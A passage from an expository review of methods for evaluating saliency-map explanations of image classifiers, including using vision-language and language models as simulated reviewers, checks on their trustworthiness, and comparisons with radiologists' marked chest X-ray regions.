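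$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{prob}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary RISE. Adding some of the PASTA score made the maps slightly neater. With $\lambda = 1$, the maps highlighted areas that had not mattered before and left out others that had. These maps are the best by PASTA's standard, but they do not explain the classifier's output, because it no longer affects them.

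Choosing among existing methods is less risky. When the researchers picked the map with the highest PASTA score for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, only slightly better than the 0.058 for all methods together.

PASTA is better suited to finding maps that look wrong. When the researchers used it to score maps from CLIP classifiers of four sizes, methods based on the network's internal activations scored lower as the classifiers got larger. Their maps for the larger classifiers had bright spots in the background, probably because large vision transformers use some background patches to store other information. Methods that only alter the input, such as RISE, did not have this problem.

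### Asking a vision-language model for a grade

A VLM can score explanations with only a prompt, whereas a rating predictor first needs thousands of human ratings. *LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to describe a vision model's output in words for people who know little about computer vision. In *AmalthAI* (2026), a platform for analysing images of cultural heritage, a VLM receives a microscope image, a Grad-CAM map and the classifier's probabilities, with instructions to explain why the classifier may have favoured the wrong class, but not to judge the answer itself.

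Descriptions like these can help with a single image, but nobody wants to read 10,000 of them to find out whether a classifier has a general problem. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* therefore adds a grade. It first uses the saliency map to black out the unimportant parts of the photograph. If $v_{xy}$ is the map's score for a pixel, between 0 and 1, the share of the pixel's brightness that remains is

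$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})\big)}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The value of $\beta$ is the importance at which a pixel keeps half its brightness, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the change from dark to visible more abrupt. The settings can decide whether a region is visible at all:

| Importance of the pixel | Brightness kept with $\beta = 0.4$, $\alpha = 25$ | Brightness kept with $\beta = 0.6$, $\alpha = 15$ |
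|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% |
| 0.7 | almost 100% | 82% |

The VLM receives the masked photograph and the classifier's answer. It describes what is visible, explains how this relates to the answer, and gives a score from 0 (random attention) to 5 (perfect attention). The researchers choose a threshold that separates high scores from low ones and sort the images into four groups:

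| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | The visible region supports the right answer | The answer is right, but the visible region doesn't support it |
| Classifier wrong | The visible region fits the wrong answer, perhaps because it shows another object | Neither the answer nor the visible region makes sense |

The top-right group is the most useful because accuracy alone would never reveal it. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a masked photograph might show only snow, and a VLM would probably give it a low score even though "wolf" was the right answer. If many images end up in this group, a developer should look for a shortcut. But the saliency method could also be the cause, since an unfaithful map of a good classifier would put images in the same group.

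### How closely the grades match people's

The researchers scored 200 images themselves and compared their average scores with those of two VLMs. The maps came from Grad-CAM on two networks. The table gives the correlations for masked images, with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 25$, and for ordinary heatmap overlays.

| VLM | Masked image | Heatmap overlay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.53 |
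| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the human annotators was 0.71. A combination of the deletion and insertion tests had a correlation of only 0.35 with the human scores. This isn't surprising, since those tests are meant to measure faithfulness, while the annotators were judging whether the map highlighted a sensible part of the image.

Masking made little difference to GPT-4o mini's scores but helped Gemini. It also improved both models' written justifications. The researchers accepted 86% of GPT-4o mini's texts for masked images and 76% for heatmap overlays. For Gemini, they accepted 79% and 54% respectively. They suggest that a heatmap's colours hide details that the VLM needs to recognise the object.

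Raising $\beta$ to 0.6 increased Gemini's correlation to 0.64, and a value of 0.7 gave 0.63. (The paper gives $\alpha$ for the best result as 25 in the text and 15 in a table.) So the masking threshold mattered more than the choice between these two VLMs. Changing the prompt mattered less. A shorter version gave 0.52 and a longer one 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the original. The researchers tried the masking settings on the same 200 images they used to report the results, so 0.64 is probably a little optimistic. With 200 images, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

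The VLM's correlation of 0.64 is more fairly compared with about 0.79 than with the 0.71 that people reach with each other. The 0.64 is a correlation with the average of several people's scores, which is less noisy than one person's scores. If any two annotators correlate at 0.71, one annotator would correlate at about 0.79 with the average of three others.

The annotators also wrote the paper. They knew what the pipeline was supposed to do and probably shared an idea of what a good map looks like, so their scores may not represent those of ordinary users.

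To test whether the pipeline could detect a biased classifier, the researchers trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs. They biased some of them by adding a red dot to the top-right corner of every cat photograph in the training data. They then ran the pipeline on 20 training images per classifier and counted how often the prediction was wrong or the VLM's score was low. Classifiers with more of these cases were more likely to be biased, with a correlation of 0.70.

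That is a good result for 20 images, but a dot in the corner is an easy shortcut to detect because it is small, far from the animal and plainly not part of a cat. A classifier that relied on a cat's collar would be harder to detect, because the visible region would still contain part of the cat. A simpler check, such as whether the map falls inside a box around the animal, might also have found the red dot just as well, but the paper doesn't compare the VLM with one.

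GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both date from 2024, and VLMs have become much better since. Current models would probably recognise the contents of a masked photograph more reliably, but their scores might not be any closer to people's. No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with current VLMs. The closest work from 2026 uses tables, text or written explanations instead of saliency maps.

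### Replaying a whole user study

A model can also take a participant's place in a complete study, including the practice cases, predictions and ratings. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) put seven language models through an earlier psychology experiment. People in that experiment saw an app's predictions about either a familiar subject, whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, or an unfamiliar one, whether a chemical was safe. Some people received causal explanations of what led to the prediction, and others received counterfactual explanations of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change.

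Each participant rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases, predicted the app's answer in 16 new cases without explanations, and said how confident they were in those predictions. For each of these three measures, the original study tested whether familiarity and explanation type each mattered and whether they interacted, which gives nine results to reproduce.

The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine results. Qwen matched all three results for predictions but had trouble with confidence, which was the hardest measure for every model. A model that matches people's predictions may still be a poor guide to how sure people feel. The larger version of Qwen 2 did much better than the smaller one, but the smaller version of Llama 3 did better than the larger one.

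Models that could see their own earlier answers generally matched people better, though less consistently. Averaging several runs of a model improved its agreement with the human results in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included the original study. Their experiment also covered only two types of explanation, both textual. They planned to use VLMs on saliency maps later.

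Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested the idea again with 14 newer models and five user studies, on subjects ranging from loan applications to film recommendations. They measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's. The average rank correlation was 0.65, and GPT-5 mini scored highest at 0.88. All 14 models had a positive average.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions, a random order would match the human order exactly one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Still, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly in the teaching study, in which people learned to make predictions from counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither. None of the five studies showed the models a saliency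 map on a photograph. When a study included importance scores, the models received them as text.

### Choosing what the VLM sees

When VLMs graded saliency maps in the 2025 tests, masked images worked better than overlays. But if a map covers only a dog's head, the VLM sees only the head in the masked image and may not realise how much of the dog is missing. Zhao and colleagues found that people care about this. Showing the original photograph next to the masked one would solve the problem. If the aim is to predict how users will react to a heatmap, the VLM should see the heatmap too.

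*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) tested a related choice for written explanations of image classifications. A VLM graded the explanations with either only the photograph being classified or also the example photographs given to the classifier. The extra photographs affected some scores but not others, so their effect is worth checking for each question separately.

The prompt should leave out the name of the explanation method. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that work with tabular data, using prompts that named the method. The faithfulness ratings depended overwhelmingly on the method, and SHAP scored highest. But the ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.13) to how much the model's output changed when the researchers removed the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, so GPT-5.4 may have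 rated SHAP highly because of its reputation.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric has to define what counts as a good map when the classifier is wrong. In *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2024) asked 31 people to rate 900 heatmaps of distorted photographs. Under their rules, a good map highlights the object when the classifier is right and something else when it is wrong. Participants still gave lower and more varied ratings when the classifier was wrong.

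The rule works when a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "ball" because there is a ball next to the dog, but it fails when the classifier mistakes a kit fox for a red fox. The classifier probably looked at the fox, but a map that highlights the fox would get a bad rating because the fox is the true object. It would be better to ask a VLM whether the highlighted region could plausibly lead someone to the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. This still measures plausibility, and *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that a convincing explanation can sway a VLM's judgement even when the answer stays the same.

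Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations on eight qualities. Its ratings for simplicity, clarity and overall interpretability were closely related, so one question might have been enough for all three.

They also compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people and reported a strong correlation of 0.69, based on 32 pairs of average ratings (four explanations rated on eight qualities). If GPT-5.4 and people both give higher ratings for clarity than for transparency, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 to −0.89. These are more useful for choosing between explanations, but none is reliable because each is based on only four explanations. A larger test should report them separately.

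### Single scores or pairwise comparisons

A VLM can score each map separately or choose the better of two maps of the same decision. Single scores are cheaper and can show that every method is bad, but a VLM may be more generous than people. Kenny and colleagues explain when this matters. Let $\mu_i$ be the average human score for method $i$, and let the model's average be $\mu_i + \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is its error. The model is certain to put methods $i$ and $j$ in the same order as people if

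$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people rate Grad-CAM 3.6 and LIME 3.1. If a VLM overrates Grad-CAM by 0.8 and LIME by 0.6, its scores are 4.4 and 3.7, which are too high but in the right order. If it overrates Grad-CAM by 0.2 and LIME by 0.9, its scores are 3.8 and 4.0, and it ranks LIME first by mistake. Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the methods are very different and people clearly prefer one. Two variants of Grad-CAM may be too similar to rank this way.

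Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of overly generous scores and can separate two maps that would both get a 4. But it doesn't remove a bias towards a certain kind of map, and it can't show whether the winner is any good. It also takes more work, since twenty methods make 190 pairs for each image, or 380 comparisons if the VLM sees each pair in both orders in case it favours the first map. A researcher could start with single scores and use pairwise comparisons only for the few highest-scoring methods.

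### Repeated runs and personas

VLMs can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run isn't enough for an important decision about a single map. In the five studies by Kenny and colleagues, samples of 100 responses reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons found in a model's full results, and samples of 300 reproduced 96.7%. These percentages measure how quickly a model's ranking settles, but they don't measure whether it matches people's, because a model with a consistent bias would settle on the wrong ranking.

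To compare methods, it is usually better to spend the budget on more images than on repeated runs. Suppose a method's scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 1.2, and between runs on the same image with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five runs on each of 50 images, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2 + 0.5^2/5}{50}} \approx 0.17$$

With one run on each of 250 images, it is

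$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2 + 0.5^2}{250}} \approx 0.08$$

Both designs require 250 scores, but the second is about twice as precise.

Some researchers also tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues used four personas: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. The end user generally gave the lowest ratings, and persona accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings. The researchers had told GPT-5.4 that the end user had no technical background and just wanted "a clear, simple explanation", so the ratings may show only that the model followed its instructions.

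The researchers averaged over all four personas before comparing them with the 48 participants, so they didn't test the personas against real developers, managers or end users. There is some reason for caution, since in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), leading models agreed with people's subjective responses to videos much less than people agreed with each other. Asking a VLM to answer "as a radiologist" may change its vocabulary and its standards, but we would need ratings from radiologists to know whether the change brings its ratings closer to theirs.

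## Checking that a simulated reviewer can be trusted

A simulated reviewer will score any explanation, even a useless one, so researchers need evidence that the score is meaningful. It makes sense to start with checks that don't require human participants, because a reviewer that fails one isn't worth comparing with people.

### Reviewers that ignore the explanation

Suppose a researcher gives a VLM a photograph and a saliency map and asks which label the classifier produced. The VLM can ignore the map, recognise a dog and answer "dog". If the classifier is right on 90% of the images, a reviewer that correctly names the object in every image scores 90%.

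Let $p$ be the classifier's accuracy on the test images, $a$ the share of its correct answers that the reviewer predicts, and $b$ the share of its errors that the reviewer predicts. Then

$$\text{score} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A reviewer that always names the right object has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its score equals $p$. On a test set with two classes where the classifier is wrong half the time, it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Explanations can also raise the score more on a balanced set like this. If a map let the reviewer also predict half of the classifier's errors, the reviewer's score would rise from 50% to 75% on the balanced set, but only from 90% to 95% on the original one.

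*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used balanced sets to test explanations of text classifiers. A language model read a description of the task, studied 20 texts with the classifier's answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new texts. The explanations were lists of concepts, each described by a few words, with a weight for each class. The language model saw the explanations only before the final test. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o mini cost about $7.

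When Poché and colleagues let the language model see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, and the researchers suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself. After they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. The same explanation method came first with all three language models they tried, but they acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

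*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 paper by Poché and mostly different co-authors, repeated the work with newer language models and more datasets. The three leading methods, one of them in a modified form, again ranked above no explanation, and the same two methods stayed near the bottom. The team also tested written justifications, as well as attribution methods, which score each word's importance and are the closest text equivalent of saliency maps.

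With the class names visible, explanations again added little. Concepts typically raised scores by one to three percentage points. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but its average lead over each of the others was less than half a point. None of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant, so a researcher could not have used this test to choose an attribution method.

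Several results suggest that the language models were mostly solving the task themselves:

- On several datasets, a language model that received only the task description and class names scored above 70%. Perfect classification would have scored 50%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Probably the same texts were hard for both models.
- Adding examples and explanations changed few answers. Predictions from any two versions of the prompt agreed 77–90% of the time on average.
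- On film reviews, the language models' answers matched the classifier's only 45–53% of the time. When they had no practice examples, they matched the true label more than 90% of the time.
- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods had the same average score, 71.2%.

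Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's answers even when its own answers differed generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, presumably because the language model could not rely on its own answer.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the language models ignored them. The experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

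The paper recommends including more of the classifier's errors and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks. For images, telling wolves from huskies by the background is a good task, because naming the animal doesn't predict the classifier's errors.

But including more errors in the test set can change the conclusion. In the 2021 experiment on belief projection, maps and examples made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. The table shows what those results would imply for two test sets if people behaved the same way on both.

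| | Classifier right on 90% of images | Classifier right on 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer that names the object | 90% | 50% |
| People without explanations | 80% | 59% |
| People with maps and examples | 75% | 61% |

The explanations appear to help on the balanced set and do harm on the ordinary one. A balanced set is better for testing whether a reviewer uses explanations at all, but researchers should report $a$ and $b$ separately and calculate the score for the mix of errors that users will meet.

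### Explanations that give away the answer

Hiding the class names stops a reviewer from answering with them directly, but an explanation can still reveal which name belongs to which label. To demonstrate this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* added a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is its own name. For example, the explanation of the answer "Class_0" would be "surgeon".

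This baseline was no better than no explanation when the real class names were visible, but it beat every real method when they were hidden. Its average score was then 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier decides. A method can therefore do well in this test just by helping the reviewer decode the labels. The paper recommends including such a baseline whenever researchers hide the class names.

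*Believing without Seeing* masks every mention of the predicted answer in a written explanation before scoring it. This only partly hides the answer, because a phrase like "a doctor holding a scalpel" would still point to "surgeon".

Saliency maps can leak the answer too. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball with grass behind them, and a classifier labels it "ball" because of the grass. A VLM given only the highlighted region would answer correctly from an unfaithful map that showed the ball. It would probably fail with a faithful map, which would show only grass, so the test would favour the unfaithful one.

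An image version of classes-as-concepts could be a box that an object detector draws around the object the classifier named. The detector receives the classifier's answer but no information about how the classifier reached it. If the box scores as well as Grad-CAM, the test can't distinguish an explanation from a label. Removing the maps before the final test stops them from directly revealing the classifier's answer. But if the researcher has also hidden the class names, a map that highlights the ball during practice can still reveal that "Class_0" means "ball".

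The shape of the highlighted region alone can be enough to identify an image's category. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories using only masks that showed which pixels a saliency method had ranked as important. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A trained agent is especially likely to learn such patterns because it sees thousands of examples.

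One control is to change the mask's shape. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares masks that follow an object's outline with "broken" masks, whose shape should contain little useful information. Another approach is to make the mask's edges harder to find. Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, instead of a flat colour.

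The new filling also made automatic tests more consistent. With a flat colour, the ranking of saliency methods from removing the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (a correlation of −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61, so leakage may have caused much of the disagreement.

Grad-CAM and LIME explain one class at a time. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that when such a method explains the predicted class, it can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out evidence for the alternatives. A reviewer that confidently predicts the classifier's answer from such an explanation may still misjudge how close the decision was.

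### Simulated people who change between conditions

In a study with people, random assignment makes the group with maps and the group without them similar on average. A simulation can use the same persona in both conditions, which could give an even better comparison if the persona stayed the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that the persona may change between conditions.

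A prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person undefined, and a language model fills in the rest from the whole conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a fitness coach who speaks technically might lead the model to play a serious athlete, while a coach who speaks in general terms might lead it to play someone less active. If the second coach gets a higher satisfaction rating, that may just be because the less active man is easier to please. Similarly, showing a persona a heatmap might lead the model to play someone who knows about machine learning, which would mix the effect of the heatmap with the effect of that knowledge.

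To detect such changes, Lin and colleagues ask about something that the experiment could not have changed in a real person, such as citizenship or race. They then compare the answers in the two conditions using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(z \mid \text{map}) - P(z \mid \text{no map})\big|$$

Here $z$ runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

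Suppose a researcher asks simulated users how much they knew about machine learning before the study. With maps, 50% answer "nothing", 30% "a little" and 20% "a lot". Without maps, the figures are 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance between the two sets of answers is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Chance alone will make the distance greater than zero, so the researcher should also calculate it between two batches from the same condition.

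In simulated surveys and conversations about books and films, Lin and colleagues found substantial differences for many models. They tried to reduce these differences by asking the persona further questions and adding a sample of the answers to its description in both conditions, repeating this until the distance fell below a threshold. This often worked, but some models hardly improved. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the differences larger, while adding details related to the experiment usually helped. In a study of saliency maps, describing the persona's experience with image classifiers would probably help more than giving its age or income.

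### Comparing several reviewers

A result may depend on which model plays the reviewer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, three of the four language models generally did slightly better with explanations, but Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four, did worse with every type. A researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that the explanations were harmful. The paper recommends using several models, favouring the better ones, and reporting the results for each. It also recommends repeating the experiment with enough random samples to get stable results, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its significance.

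However, agreement between reviewers is not enough to show that they can be trusted. The other three models gave the same answer about 85% of the time, but they all seem to have taken the same shortcut.

The kind of test also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5 mini saw each of three language models' answers to one question about a passage, with or without an explanation, and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

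| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A second reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, also benefited most from step-by-step reasoning, and the most important sentence was again the best of the attribution explanations.

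The researchers then ran a teacher–student test on the same three models. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the students, although the most important sentence had been a clear second for GPT-5 mini. The two tests agreed best on step-by-step reasoning. But the correlations between them, including the weak or negative ones for attribution explanations, are each based on only three models and two closely related accuracy measures, so their exact values mean little.

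Which test to trust depends on how people will use the explanations. The test with GPT-5 mini is closer to their situation if they will see a saliency map while making a decision, and the teacher–student test is closer if they will study maps to learn how a classifier behaves.

As a control, the researchers also gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 for predicting the other models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama. A similar control would be useful for images, where a researcher could swap in a map of the same photograph from a different classifier. If the substitute helps almost as much, the original map is mostly drawing attention to the object.

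### How closely people agree with each other

A simulated reviewer that passes these checks may still disagree with people. People also disagree with each other, so a more realistic standard than perfect agreement is for the reviewer to agree with a person as much as another person would.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, 673 American adults each rated two short videos on 17 scales, such as how emotional or dramatic they were. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni received the same videos and a profile of each participant, and predicted that person's ratings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, both models scored 0.14, about half the 0.29 agreement between people. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the scores to 0.23 for Gemini and 0.19 for Qwen. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini's score to 0.07 and left Qwen's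 unchanged, perhaps because people rate videos on a quick impression.

The two models had the same level of agreement but made different errors. Gemini's ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 for people. But it was better at identifying which ratings would be relatively high or low, with a correlation of 0.38 against Qwen's 0.24.

This difference matters when a researcher wants to rank explanation methods. Here is an example with invented ratings:

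| Method | People | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| LIME | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Reviewer B's ratings are closer to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.67 points compared with 2 for Reviewer A. But Reviewer A puts the methods in the right order, while Reviewer B can't rank them. To decide whether any method is good enough to use, the researcher would first have to correct Reviewer A's ratings using human data.

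### Too little variety

Qwen's answers clustered near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for people. This smaller spread can make a result look more certain than it is.

Suppose two methods differ by 0.3 points, with 100 ratings each. With the human standard deviation, the standard error of the difference is

$$1.43\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.20$$

so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and is not statistically significant. With Qwen's standard deviation, the standard error is only 0.12, and the same difference is about 2.6 standard errors. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a human study would also recruit too few people. The number required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the plan would call for only about a third of the participants needed.

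Averages can also hide real disagreement. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it, or did neither, then asked the same people about the photograph the caption described. Five people judged each of the 225 pairs.

The photographs did not reduce overall disagreement. All five people agreed on only 92 of the 225 photographs. When they split three to two, their average confidence was still 4.8 out of 6, so many of them were probably not just guessing. A saliency map could likewise seem clear to some users and misleading to others, and a single average rating would not show this.

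Riedler and colleagues then tested 13 VLMs with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the three answers with the shares of people who chose them, again using the total variation distance. The lowest distance was 0.19 for captions and 0.39 for photographs. The distance would be 0.4 if three of five people answered "follows" and the model assigned that answer a probability of 1. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's, so a VLM's uncertainty is a poor predictor of which images people will disagree about.

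The models were particularly bad at recognising contradictions. Molmo2-8B, the most accurate model on photographs, was right on 88% of the photographs where most people chose "follows" but 22% of those where most chose "contradicts". A VLM that grades saliency maps might have a similar weakness and accept a region as support for the classifier's answer when people would reject it. Researchers should therefore test it on some maps that people consider bad.

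Personas don't reliably restore the missing variety. In the video study, both models gave higher ratings when playing younger participants, although real ratings didn't differ significantly by age. Both models also understated a real difference between women and men. When the researchers shuffled the profiles between participants, Gemini's agreement with people fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but Qwen's fell only to 0.12, so Qwen was making little use of the profiles. The same test would show whether telling a VLM to answer as a particular user has any real effect on its ratings of maps.

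### Whether the study reaches the same conclusion

The most direct check is to run the same study with people. Gröner and Chiou (2026) did this with 30 people and GPT-4o in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Participants edited summaries to suit an audience, such as children, while a system tried to learn their preferences.

In the simulation, two methods of learning preferences beat a non-learning system after one round, then stopped improving. With people, only one of the methods improved over time, and the researchers doubted that result because participants in that group had mostly deleted sentences. When editing for children, GPT-4o produced texts averaging 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. The human groups had only 8 to 13 members, so their results are uncertain too. But the simulation did not reveal that participants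 might take shortcuts, which is the sort of problem a pilot study should find.

### A protocol

A researcher comparing saliency methods could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Write down the rule for stopping.** Decide which results would make the simulation untrustworthy before seeing any of them. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason to excuse a reviewer that supports the preferred method.
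2. **Run the baselines.** Test the reviewer without a map and with a box around the object that the classifier named. Report accuracy separately for the classifier's correct answers and its errors.
3. **Use random and swapped maps.** Try random regions of the same size, maps from other photographs, and maps of the same photograph from another classifier.
4. **Repeat the test with several reviewer models.** Choose models from different developers. If they play personas, check that the personas stay the same between conditions.
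5. **Run a human pilot on a subset.** Include a condition without maps, the methods that the simulation ranked highest and lowest, and one from the middle. Have several people judge each image, so that their agreement with each other can serve as the yardstick.
6. **Apply the rule.** Run the full simulation only if the reviewer has passed.

The rule might be to stop if swapped maps retain more than half of the benefit, if the reviewer models disagree about which method is best, or if people reverse the order of the highest- and lowest-ranked methods. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a researcher choosing a method for a hospital should set stricter ones than a researcher deciding which methods to study next.

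The pilot has to be large enough for the rule to work. If people are right about 65% of the time and each condition has 300 answers, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions extends about 7.6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The interval would be wider in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be related. A pilot of this size can confirm a difference of 15 points but not one of 3. If the simulation separates two methods by only 3 points, the researcher should treat them as tied or run a larger human study.

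## How medical experts assess the maps themselves

Comparing a simulated reviewer with people is hardest in medicine, because the people needed for the comparison are specialists with little time. Researchers in medical imaging usually check a saliency map by comparing it with a region that an expert has marked on the image, or by asking experts to rate or describe the map. Marked regions save expert time because researchers can reuse them for every new method.

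### Measuring overlap with a marked region

The expert outlines the abnormality or draws a box around it. The researcher then chooses a threshold and keeps only the pixels whose importance reaches it. If $B$ is the set of remaining pixels and $R$ is the expert's region, intersection over union (IoU) is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}$$

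The overlap score is 1 if the map's highlighted area and the expert's region are identical, and 0 if they don't overlap. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in the map. If that pixel is inside the expert's region, it counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

In this invented example, a saliency map divides a chest X-ray into 16 squares. The bold numbers are in the region a radiologist marked.

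| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.9** | **0.4** |
| Row 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The highest score, 0.9, is inside the region, so the map scores a hit. Its IoU depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Squares highlighted | Highlighted squares in the region | Squares in either area | IoU |
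|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |

If the top-right square contained the side marker and scored 1.0 instead of 0, the map would count as a miss in the pointing game, but its IoU at a threshold of 0.3 would fall only from 0.57 to 0.50.

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the threshold on real chest X-rays. It tested seven VLMs, used here as the classifiers being explained, not as simulated reviewers. The overlap score was the Dice coefficient, which is related to IoU and equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the best possible one raised the score by 11.8 percentage points for one model but only 0.4 for another. A fixed threshold can therefore make a map look bad just because its values are on an unusual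 scale. But finding the best threshold requires images that experts have already marked, so the higher score may be too optimistic for new patients.

### How well maps match radiologists' marks

An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second expert would do. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues therefore compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as lung lesions and enlarged hearts. All seven did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

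More recent work with the same marked X-rays shows that the gap remains. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied Grad-CAM to a newer classifier and compared its hit rates with the human ones from 2022:

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.308 | 0.718 |
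| Lung opacity | 0.424 | 0.559 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.516 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The radiologist did no better than Grad-CAM's 0.516 for consolidation, a score that would look poor on its own. For an enlarged heart, the gap between them is very large.

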